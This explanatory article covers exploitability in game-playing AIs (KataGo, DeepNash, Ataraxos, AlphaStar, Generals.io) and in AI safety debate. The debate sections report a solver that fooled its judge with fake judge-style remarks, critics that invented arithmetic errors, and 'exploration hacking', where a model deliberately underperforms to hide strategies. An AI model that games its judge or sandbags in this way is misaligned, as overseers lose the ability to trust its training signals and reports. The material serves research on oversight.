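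This affects how likely anyone is to exploit the weakness in practice, but not the estimate itself, since exploitability is defined against an opponent who knows the target's whole strategy. The access was realistic for KataGo, because anyone can download the program. It was needed only to discover the attack. People who copied the attack beat programs such as FineArt, whose code is not public, without access to any program's network. A private program may therefore be at risk if it shares a weakness with a public one.

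The objection is stronger when the target changes. Each repair to KataGo stopped the existing responder, and the attackers had to train more before they could win again. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The attacker would then no longer have the frozen target that all of these methods need, though someone who already knew the general idea of the ring attack might still adapt it faster than the program could adapt to it.

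## What has been measured in Stratego and StarCraft?

Unlike KataGo, the strongest agents for Stratego and real-time strategy games have mostly played against people and older programs, not trained responders. Researchers have measured exploitability exactly only in much smaller games, where they can compare the algorithms that trained the Stratego agents.

### Why a Stratego range cannot be listed

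Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of the board before play begins. Most pieces have a rank, and each side has six bombs and a flag, which never move. The players take turns moving. Each can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

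Perolat and colleagues put the number of possible starting arrangements at 10^66 for each player, but that appears to be the number for both players together. The pieces fill all 40 starting squares, and pieces of the same rank are interchangeable, so one player has

$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,(4!)^3\,3!\,2!}\approx1.4\times10^{33}$$

choices. Squaring this gives about 2 × 10^66. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) also reports a little over 10^33.

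Even the smaller number is too large for LBR and ISMCTS-BR, which both have to list the target's range. At a billion arrangements per second, listing a Stratego range once would take more than three million times the age of the universe.

The list of possible arrangements shrinks during play because every clash identifies pieces. If the target has eight unidentified pieces left, all of different ranks, only 40,320 arrangements remain. A responder could then compute an exact range, but it would need another method for the earlier part of the game.

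A responder trained with DQN or PPO doesn't need a range. Perolat and colleagues call it intractable to estimate a best response during training, when the target keeps changing and the estimate soon goes out of date. Training a single responder against their finished agent, DeepNash, would be a much smaller job, but still expensive. According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips, which a rival team estimates would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices. The main attack on KataGo used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The same share for DeepNash would cost $420,000 to $630,000, though the share may differ in a game with hidden pieces.

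### DeepNash

DeepNash learned entirely from self-play and uses no search. Its algorithm, regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), is meant to stop the two sides from endlessly chasing each other's latest strategy. It gives each player a reference policy and charges the player for departing from it. Suppose player $i$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a)$, where the reference policy has probability $\rho_i(a)$, and the opponent $j$ takes action $b$. Player $i$'s payoff $r_i$ becomes

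$$r_i-\eta\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\rho_i(a)}+\eta\ln\frac{\pi_j(b)}{\rho_j(b)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull. The last term hands player $i$ whatever the opponent is charged, so the game stays zero-sum. With these payoffs the strategies settle at a single point. It is usually not an equilibrium of the real game, but the algorithm makes it the new reference policy and starts again.

In the coin game, with $\eta=1$ and fair coins as the reference policies, the row player settles at 49% heads and the column player at 39%. Using those strategies as the new references leads to 43% and 35%. Further rounds spiral in on the equilibrium, where both play heads 40% of the time.

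For games like this one, the process provably converges. DeepNash departs from the proof by using a neural network instead of exact probabilities and by running a fixed number of learning steps before each change of reference. When it plays, it also discards very unlikely moves and filters out some obvious mistakes. Perolat and colleagues nevertheless say that DeepNash converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy, and that it is robust against opponents who try to exploit it. Their evidence for this in Stratego is match results, which don't give a value for ε.

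In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked matches over two weeks on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42 of them. Its rating of 1,799 placed it third for the year, behind players rated 1,868 and 1,831. It also won at least 97.1% of its games against each of eight older programs. It played 800 games against each of five of these programs and lost between 0.1% and 2.1% of the games in each series.

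Equilibrium play guarantees a result only on average, so even a perfect equilibrium strategy could lose some of those games, as Perolat and colleagues point out. Most of DeepNash's few losses to a program called Celsius1.1 came when Celsius1.1 used a high-ranking piece to capture others early, a gamble that usually failed.

Stratego has the same rules for both sides, so its value is zero, apart from any advantage in moving first. An opponent must therefore average above zero against DeepNash to prove a weakness. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the Gravon players averaged at best −0.68 and Celsius1.1 averaged −0.96. These are good results for DeepNash, but because they are below zero, they are useless as lower bounds on its exploitability. None of the programs had trained against DeepNash, and the human players had only two weeks.

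One person, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and co-author of the paper, did look for DeepNash's weaknesses over a long period. He worked with the team from June 2021, testing successive versions, and the team used what he found to improve the next one. This made DeepNash stronger, but once developers have fixed the flaws a tester found, that tester's failure to find more is weaker evidence than a newcomer's would be.

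DeepNash's starting arrangements are a natural first target for a responder because they follow patterns. DeepNash almost always puts its flag on the back row, often behind bombs, and frequently puts its two strongest pieces on opposite sides of the board. It can still produce billions of arrangements, which Perolat and colleagues present as protection against opponents who look for patterns. The patterns may not be mistakes, since optimal play may also favour certain arrangements. A trained responder would learn the frequencies from experience and show whether they weaken DeepNash's play.

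### Ataraxos and the player who could study it

In November 2025, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues) announced Ataraxos, a much stronger and cheaper agent. Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 graphics processors, and a second network took four more days on four processors. Infobae puts the total cost below $8,000. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the agent played 163 million games against itself, about 1/34 as many as DeepNash.

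Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before it moves. Its second network, the belief network, generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces based on how the pieces have moved. The program tries candidate moves on the resulting boards. According to chrisg777's (2025) notes on a lecture by Sokota, it then plays each game forward for a number of moves, averages its estimates of the final positions and uses the averages to adjust its move probabilities.

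Neither the paper's abstract nor the team's online game archive mentions a responder trained against Ataraxos. The nearest thing to one is a human opponent, Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who played 20 games against it over three weeks in July 2025. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* notes that Niemeijer knew the program played a fixed strategy, so he could look for a weakness and use it in later games. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the program.

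As in an exploitability test, the target was frozen and the opponent was free to adapt. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game, so the lower bound is again uninformative. But he won at most one of the last five games, and the probability of that would have been only 1.6% if he had been using a plan that won three quarters of the time. So he almost certainly had no such plan by then.

Twenty games is still very little practice. Niemeijer also had no games from a trained responder to study, unlike the Go expert who beat KataGo by hand.

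Ataraxos also played at the 2025 world championship, and press accounts of its record differ slightly. Infobae reports 39 wins and 2 losses against top players, while InternetUA reports 38 wins in 40 games against participants who challenged it. Either record is extraordinary for a player, but it is weak evidence of how Ataraxos would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

Training such an adversary now looks affordable. At 14% of the target's training cost, it would come to about $1,100, although playing against Ataraxos with its search switched on would cost more. The belief network might also help. If it learned from self-play, it estimates the hidden pieces of an opponent that plays like Ataraxos, which is what a responder to Ataraxos needs to know. It could replace the range that is too long to list, much as Timbers and colleagues suggested for games where ISMCTS-BR fails.

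Barrage Stratego, a faster variant, would be easier still. Each player has eight pieces, two of them identical, and both players can see which squares are occupied. That leaves 8!/2 = 20,160 ways to assign identities to a player's pieces, about 15 times the number of two-card hands in poker. An explicit range would fit in memory, so ISMCTS-BR should be able to run there. Perolat and colleagues and Infobae describe only match results for Barrage. Pipeline PSRO beat older bots, winning at most 81% of its games against any of them, and Ataraxos beat three world champions.

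### The same training algorithms in games small enough to solve

Rudolph and colleagues measured exact exploitability for seven learning algorithms in five smaller games. The seven include R-NaD, which trained DeepNash, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) identify MMD as the basis of Ataraxos. Several people worked on both Ataraxos and the comparison of the seven algorithms.

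Four of the games hide the opponent's moves on a small board. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the players try to get three in a row without seeing each other's marks. In Dark Hex, played here on nine cells, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges and the other the left and right edges. A player who picks an occupied cell learns that it is taken and chooses again. In the "abrupt" versions, that player loses the turn instead. The fifth game is a form of Liar's Dice in which each player hides two five-sided dice.

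| Game | Information states | Value to first player | Exploitability of discounted CFR | Exploitability of fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.0004 | 0.102 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.0004 | 0.287 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.0010 | 0.193 |
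| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | – | – |

The last two columns come from discounted CFR and fictitious play, which store a probability for every information state and update all of them 512 times. Discounted CFR is a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that gives less weight to early rounds. Fictitious play repeatedly computes a best response to the average of all earlier strategies.

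The exact calculation avoids writing out the game tree. It represents player 1's strategy as a vector $x$ with one entry for each sequence of that player's own moves and observations, and player 2's as a similar vector $y$. A matrix $A$ contains the payoffs, weighted by chance, and player 1's average payoff is

$$x^\top A y$$

If player 2 is the target, $y$ is fixed, and multiplying it by $A$ gives a score for each of player 1's sequences. A backward pass then picks the best action at every information state. The vectors are about a thousand times smaller than the tree, and the program recalculates the entries of $A$ as it needs them instead of storing them all.

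Dark Hex on nine cells is a poor test of play with hidden information because the first player has a strategy that never randomizes and always wins. Rudolph and colleagues proved this by playing the strategy against an opponent who moves at random. Such an opponent has some chance of making any possible sequence of moves, so a strategy that always beats it must beat every opponent. The proof doesn't carry over to the abrupt version, where the first player's value is only 0.384.

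For the main experiment, they tested 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game and trained every combination three times, for 10 million steps each time, making 5,250 runs. To keep a lucky run from deciding the result, they then retrained the five best combinations for each algorithm and game from ten new random seeds each, which added 1,750 runs.

The simplest algorithms, PPO, a related method called PPG, and MMD, did best, with roughly equal results. All three are policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. R-NaD sometimes matched them but was usually more exploitable, as was NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play. PSRO, which builds a population of best responses, usually did much worse, and ESCHER, a neural form of counterfactual regret minimization, was never competitive. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

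Rudolph and colleagues report that MMD has an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex, close to the approximate values of 0.15 and 0.20 in the original MMD paper. If no game were drawn, 0.14 would mean that an opponent who alternates seats could win 57% of the time. Discounted CFR's exploitability was at least 200 times lower in both games. Calculating exploitability therefore reveals clear weaknesses in the best neural methods, even in a game played on nine cells.

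### How much of this carries over to Stratego?

The comparison favours the kind of algorithm behind Ataraxos over the kind behind DeepNash. Ataraxos was also the stronger agent, with far fewer training games, but it had better hardware, a new simulator and search at play time, so we can't credit its success in Stratego to the algorithm alone.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games resemble each other, that they tested only one representative of each older family, and that preliminary runs suggested every algorithm would have kept improving beyond 10 million steps. They do not expect the same ranking in every game. *NashDreamer* provides some evidence that the ranking varies, since it estimated that R-NaD had about half the NashConv of MMD in 13-card Goofspiel.

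Tuning is a further obstacle, because the policy-gradient methods depended heavily on the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas widely used libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues could compare settings by their exact exploitability, but a team working on Stratego has to compare them by playing matches, and the setting that wins the most matches may not be the least exploitable.

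Stratego games are also much longer. A game of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe ends after at most nine marks, while InternetUA reports that Stratego games can last 2,000 moves. In a long game, an agent can reach many positions that it never met in training, and an opponent can exploit it by steering it into just one kind that it misjudges. KataGo had this kind of weakness. Small games can show that an algorithm is bad at approaching an equilibrium, but low exploitability in them is only mild evidence of low exploitability in Stratego. These results also apply only to the training algorithms, not to the finished agents, because DeepNash filters its moves and Ataraxos adds a search.

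### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Players can see only part of the map, and there is no practical way to list what an opponent might be doing in the rest of it. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players in 2019, was the best-known agent trained with exploiters.

Straka and colleagues divide such training into two loops. The inner loop improves one agent against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop decides who is in the pool. In plain self-play, the pool contains only the agent's current version. AlphaStar's pool was a *league* with three kinds of agent. Main agents were meant to play well in general. Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their particular weaknesses. League exploiters trained against the whole league, including saved versions from earlier in training,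 to find weaknesses that many members shared.

The system periodically added a frozen copy of an exploiter to the league so that the main agents had to keep beating it. It could then reset the exploiter to a network trained on human games, which encouraged it to find a new weakness instead of refining the old one.

An exploiter of this kind is used to train the main agent rather than to measure its exploitability. Suppose the game is evenly matched and a main exploiter wins 70% of its games against the current main agent, which proves that this version has an exploitability of at least 0.4. The main agent then trains on those games, and the exploiter's win rate falls to 20%. The main agent has learned to handle one attack, but nobody has searched for the best attack on its new version. Similarly, the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go produced a network that could handle the earlier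 responders but lost most of its low-search games to a separately trained responder.

The two jobs also call for different amounts of training. A league exploiter is useful once it wins often enough for the main agents to learn from it, and training it further would take computing away from them. A responder used to measure exploitability should train until it stops improving, then train again from a different starting point. An exploiter that starts by imitating people can play competently from the first game, which avoids the problem that made the chess responders of Timbers and colleagues fail, but it is likely to try human-like strategies first.

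Training against exploiters does not guarantee low exploitability either. Perolat and colleagues describe AlphaStar's method as inspired by PSRO, while Rudolph and colleagues list it among the descendants of fictitious play. PSRO keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly adds a best response trained against a mixture of them. It eventually reaches an equilibrium if the best responses are exact, but with trained responses it had high exploitability in the exact measurements. The table shows the exploitability of PSRO's final strategies, where 1 is the worst possible.

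| Game | Best tenth of settings | Median | Best tenth, longer responder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 or lower | 1.00 | 0.97 or lower |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 or lower | 1.00 | 0.93 or lower |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 or lower | 0.99 | 0.88 or lower |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 or lower | 0.99 | 0.93 or lower |

Giving each responder twenty times as much practice increased exploitability, probably because all runs had about the same total budget. Runs with better-trained responders therefore had fewer of them, and a small population leaves many attacks untried. These figures show that a program can train against its own best responses throughout and still end up close to maximally exploitable. They are not estimates of AlphaStar's exploitability, because AlphaStar trained its members side by side, had a far larger budget, and started from human games.

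### Generals.io, without a league

Straka and colleagues asked whether the outer loop is necessary in a large real-time game. They chose Generals.io, an online game played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player expands across the map, builds an army and tries to capture the enemy's general. Players see only their own cells and adjacent cells, and both move at the same time, twice a second.

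The agent was trained using PPO with an entropy bonus, playing only against its own latest version. It learned from wins and losses alone, with no human games, in seven days on four GPUs. One fixed version then played on the public ladder for two months, finishing first in all ten weekly standings and winning 946 of 1,147 rated games.

The evaluation consists of standings, ratings and match records against people and older programs, and does not include a responder trained against the final agent. The two highest-rated humans would have had to win more than 50% of their games to prove a weakness, and both fell well short. One, known as Mithraaaa, won 67 of 256 games, and the other, shimatetsu, won 18 of 50. Playing 256 games against an unchanging opponent gave Mithraaaa far more practice than Niemeijer had in Stratego, but only a tiny fraction of what a trained responder would get.

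Some comparisons between agents give positive lower bounds, although nobody intended them as exploitability tests. An earlier Generals.io program, zero v3, won 71.9% of its games against a variant trained without extra rewards for intermediate progress, so the variant's exploitability is at least 0.44. Its developers called the variant's strategy overly aggressive and exploitable.

The new agent's own training provides another example. Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They expected the averaged network to stay effective against opponents that the latest network no longer met, and so to handle a wider range of opponents. Near the end of three large training runs, the averaged network was still 32 Elo points ahead of the latest one, which corresponds to winning about 55% of games between them. The latest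 networks were therefore exploitable by at least 0.09 on average. It is still unknown whether the averaged network is harder to exploit, because beating one opponent doesn't establish that it is robust against a wider range.

A direct test would take little compute. Training the agent took 28 processor-days, and 14% of that, the share that was enough against KataGo, is about four days on a single graphics processor. Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million game turns per second on one processor, so an outside group could train the responder.

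## What does exploitability mean in a debate between language models?

The rules of Stratego and StarCraft determine who has won, but a debate between language models is decided by a judge, who can be wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such debates as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't easily check. In this zero-sum game, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner.

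Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debate ends, without knowing everything about both places. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question. They hope that, if the claim holds, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and self-play can find an approximate equilibrium.

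An exploitability test measures how often a model trained to win with false answers beats an honest one. The parts of the poker test carry over as follows.

| Poker | Debate |
|---|---|
| Target | A frozen honest debater, which always argues for the correct answer |
| Responder | A model trained to win with a false answer |
| One hand | One question |
| Information state | The question, the statements so far and the debater's own private reasoning |
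| Chips won | The judge's verdict |
| Rules of the game | The judge, the order of turns and any word limits |

The verdict can be a fraction. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model solved a mathematics problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These payoffs sum to one instead of zero, which doesn't change either side's best strategy. The dishonest side is the solver when the solution is wrong and the critic when it is right.

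### The honest debater and the protocol

Fix the judge, the rules and a set of questions. Write $w(h,d)$ for the share of debates that a dishonest debater $d$ wins against an honest debater $h$. The most that any dishonest debater could win against $h$ is

$$W(h)=\max_d w(h,d)$$

A more skilful honest debater would hold its opponents to less. The lowest dishonest win rate that any honest debater could enforce is the weakness of the protocol itself:

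$$W^*=\min_h\max_d w(h,d)$$

$W^*$ is the game value for the dishonest debater. If it is 40%, even perfect honest play loses 40% of debates to the best liar, perhaps because the judge falls for certain tricks. The exploitability of a particular honest debater $h$ is the additional share of debates it loses to the best liar because of its own mistakes, $\varepsilon(h)=W(h)-W^*$.

If a trained dishonest debater has a shortfall of $s$, its win rate, apart from luck in the scoring debates, is

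$$w(h,d)=W^*+\varepsilon(h)-s$$

As in poker, the measured win rate is a lower bound on $W(h)$, the best possible win rate against that honest debater. It doesn't bound the protocol's weakness from either side, because a weak honest debater pushes it above $W^*$ and a weak responder pushes it down. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of the protocol | 10% | 45% |
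| Added by the honest debater's mistakes | +30 | +5 |
| Lost through the responder's shortfall | −10 | −20 |
| Measured dishonest win rate | 30% | 30% |

Both laboratories report 30%. Laboratory A has a sound protocol but a weak honest debater, and training that debater further could lower the best dishonest win rate from 40% to 10%. In laboratory B, no amount of such training could lower that rate below 45%, so the laboratory needs a better judge or different rules.

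Theory can sometimes bound a protocol's $W^*$ directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a debate about the result of a long computation, in which an honest debater with limited computing power has a strategy that secures a fixed payoff against every opponent. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the guarantee for true claims as a win rate of at least two thirds, so $W^*$ is at most one third for the problems it covers. The guarantee applies only to the honest debater's strategy, so a trained debater that hasn't learned that strategy may do much worse.

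Low exploitability can also be meaningless if the game is badly set up. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a debater who must dispute another's answers and is scored by its worst case over all possible sequences of questions. In the worst case, every answer it disputes is correct, and it loses every round whatever it says. Every strategy therefore has the same worst case, so by this standard even useless strategies have zero exploitability. Giving the honest debater the correct side of every question avoids this problem.

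### What a poker researcher would miss

Poker players alternate seats, so the value of the game averaged over both seats is zero. Debaters can alternate who speaks first, but one still has to defend the truth and the other a falsehood, so the value isn't known in advance, and an honest debater that loses 30% of its debates could be playing perfectly.

In limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues bracketed the game's unknown value with two exact best responses, one in each seat. Someone could try the same in debate by training a dishonest model against a fixed honest one, and an honest model against a fixed dishonest one. With exact best responses, the dishonest side's win rates in the two matchups would enclose $W^*$. Trained models fall short of exact best responses, which narrows the bracket from both ends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $W^*$ is 25% and exact best responses would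 give a bracket of 10% to 40%. If the trained honest model only lowers the dishonest win rate to 30%, and the trained dishonest model only raises it to 35%, the resulting bracket is 30% to 35%, which excludes $W^*$.

LBR and ISMCTS-BR won't work either, because they need the target's range. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, each debater reasons privately before it writes the text the others see. That reasoning is its hidden state, and it might include a flaw the debater has noticed and is saving for its rebuttal. Nobody can list all the possible hidden states. A responder could still sample many replies to a draft argument from a frozen debater and see which ones the judge prefers, but the samples can miss a rare, strong reply.

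A search for the best response in a debate cannot score every possible statement. In no-limit hold'em, a player chooses among at most about 20,000 bet sizes at one turn. If each word of a 100-word statement had only ten sensible options, there would be 10^100 possible statements. The search therefore has to use a language model to propose a few candidates, and it will miss arguments that the model rarely writes.

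The most awkward difference from poker is the score. Winning is all that matters in a poker hand, and the chips show who won. In a debate, the verdict only shows who persuaded the judge, so the researcher must know the right answer to tell whether the winner was honest. Kenton and colleagues therefore used mathematics problems with reference answers, which they kept out of the main training. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and results from checkable questions may not carry over. Kenton and colleagues expect false arguments to be harder to spot when there is no clear right answer.

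A correct final answer doesn't establish that the argument for it was sound. Holland and colleagues add that a debater often has several winning arguments and can pick the ones that also push the judge towards some unrelated belief. Counting false verdicts would not detect this influence.

### Why a dishonest debater may be weak

A responder can be weak for reasons familiar from games, such as too little training or a bad starting point, or for reasons specific to language models.

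Reinforcement learning for language models commonly includes a KL penalty, which penalizes departures from a reference policy, as in DeepNash's training. The reference policy is usually the model before this training. Suppose that model uses a certain trick once in a million debates, and that the trick wins 90% of the time while everything else wins 50%. If the penalty's strength is 0.1, the odds of using the trick under the best penalized policy are $e^{(0.9-0.5)/0.1}\approx55$ times as high, so it appears in about 55 debates per million. The measured win rate stays at about 50%, although a best response would win 90%. Further training under the same penalty would not change that.

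In ordinary training, the penalty keeps the model's text fluent and makes it harder for the model to learn tricks that fool the judge. In an exploitability test, the researcher is looking for those tricks, and even gibberish is a real weakness of the protocol if it persuades the judge.

Many models are also trained to be honest, and may refuse to defend a false answer or defend it badly. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to mislead the judge, it sometimes gave itself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A critic with similar instructions often missed blatant errors or conceded. With further training, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was an easier way to win. A dishonest responder therefore needs a reward that it can't earn by being right. The researcher can assign it the false answer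 and count only the debates in which it defends that answer.

It is hard to tell when such a responder has had enough training. If both debaters are learning, the win rate between them can stay level while both improve, so Kenton and colleagues also played each version against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Freezing the honest debater removes this problem but not the noise in the judge's feedback. In a side experiment, they trained critics on frozen solutions, using the reference answers. A critic learned to recognize correct solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. A dishonest debater's learning curve could be flat for the same reason, in which case it would be weak evidence of the honest debater's skill.

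A language model might have a reason to lose on purpose, unlike a poker responder. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy because it doesn't want training to reinforce that strategy. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it would prefer people not to know about. Luck and poorly chosen settings weaken responders more or less at random, but deliberate underperformance would make the exploitability estimate too low specifically when the model had something to hide.

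Buhl and colleagues propose a test much like an exploitability test. They would freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is evidence that she had not been holding back. This inference holds only if Bob is trying. In their plan both players come from the same agent, so Bob could hold back for the same reason as Alice, and her reward would stay high. They also suggest drawing many arguments from a trusted model and keeping the best. If those beat the trained debater's arguments, the debater clearly could have earned more reward. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and expect to need new methods that examine a model's internals.

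### Safety arguments that need an equilibrium

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent learns honesty through debate, and two of the argument's four main claims concern the debate game. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. This is roughly a claim about how exploitable the trained debaters are. The second, which is roughly a claim about the protocol, is that the agent answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

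A trained responder can refute the equilibrium claim by finding a large gain, but it can't establish the claim, because it supplies only lower bounds on exploitability. Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from training, which they treat as evidence only of a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. In Go, several of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained had stopped improving against networks that a later adversary beat easily. Buhl and colleagues list the possibility that training gets stuck as an open problem, and conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

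They had in mind a specific protocol, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. It addresses a weakness of earlier protocols, in which one debater splits a claim into parts and the other picks a part to attack. For example, a large number may be the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to establish that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that some range does, but can't say which without factoring the number, which is infeasible. With unlimited computing power, the honest debater could find the range and expose the lie. The value of $W^*$ therefore depends on how much computing power the debaters have.

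In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob assigns a probability to each. Alice must then pick a part where Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob can spread a little doubt over all the parts, and Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

The guarantee concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob plays a best response to it. It also requires that Alice can break nearly every question into parts she can answer, and that the conclusion is not too sensitive to errors in them. A number $\rho$ measures this sensitivity. If two thirds of all studies support a drug and the claim is that a majority does, $\rho$ is 4. With $d$ rounds, Alice answers more than a share $1-5\delta$ of questions correctly in every equilibrium that is exact to within

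$$\alpha<\frac{\delta}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

For $\rho=4$, five rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the guarantee of 95% correct answers requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0000024 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. This tolerance is 1% of an honest Alice's average payoff against an honest Bob, which is about 0.00024 per debate. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 1.7 billion debates to measure an average payoff with a standard error as small as the tolerance.

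Here Bob, the honest debater, is the responder. Alice may lie, and Bob has to find the best reply to whatever she does. If his reply isn't good enough, training can reward Alice for false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Alice's average payoff is a measure of whether training has succeeded, but a high payoff could also mean that Bob is weak. They prove that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing than Alice, but the procedure that constructs him can't be run in practice because it uses the true answers at every step. For real training, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something near a best response.

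A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), lets Bob either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts or choose one part to debate further. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug when a majority does not, she must be misreporting at least a sixth of all the studies. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false part if he picks at random from the studies she counts as supportive. Over five rounds, his chance of following the lie to the end is at least one in 4^5, or 1,024, so the debate has to be repeated thousands of times. In return, honesty is the best strategy on each individual question whatever the opponent does, provided the human judgements at the end are right. The guarantee no longer depends on the opponent being near equilibrium, but training still has to produce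 a debater that follows the honest strategy.

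## What have experiments with trained debaters measured?

No published experiment appears to have trained a dishonest debater against a frozen honest one, or measured how a dishonest debater's win rate rises with its search budget. Most experiments have improved both sides at once, and a few have trained a model to fool a judge with no opponent. Some of the results still provide some evidence of how often a dishonest model can win, although the researchers had other aims.

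### A solver and a critic that learn together

Kenton and colleagues trained a single network, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both solver and critic in mathematics debates, so both sides changed during training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. For comparison, they also trained a solver without a critic.

The solver without a critic soon learned to fool the judge, partly by writing remarks that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such remarks. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver trained with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for the solver without one and 77.3% for a solver trained on the reference answers.

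This is good evidence that a critic improves training, but it doesn't give the dishonest win rate. A dishonest debater wins when the judge rejects a correct solution or accepts a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues summarize both kinds of error in one number, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. The table shows two invented judges that each assess 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions.

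| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions rejected | 7 of 70 (10%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 (30%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A critic who attacks correct solutions wins nearly three times as often in front of judge B, yet the coefficient is the same. The coefficient could therefore stay stable while a weakness on one side grows.

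Preliminary runs without a word limit are more informative about exploitability. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and won on almost every problem. The solver could answer a little under two thirds of the problems even before training, so unless its accuracy collapsed, the critic must have beaten most of the correct solutions. The critic's win rate against correct solutions would be a valid lower bound on the solver's exploitability at that point, and would be close to the maximum. Kenton and colleagues do not report this win rate.

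Limits of 50 to 150 words per critique mostly stopped the critic from dominating, although it still did so occasionally at 150 words. The limits may have reduced the protocol's own weakness, $W^*$, or only made the winning tricks too hard for the critic to find with the training it received. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, critics instructed to mislead invented arithmetic errors. They continued to do so despite training, and the judge kept believing them.

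In other preliminary runs, they froze the critic and trained only the solver, which worked no better than having no critic. As in an exploitability test, one side was fixed while the other learned. But the solver could win by being right, so it didn't have to find convincing lies.

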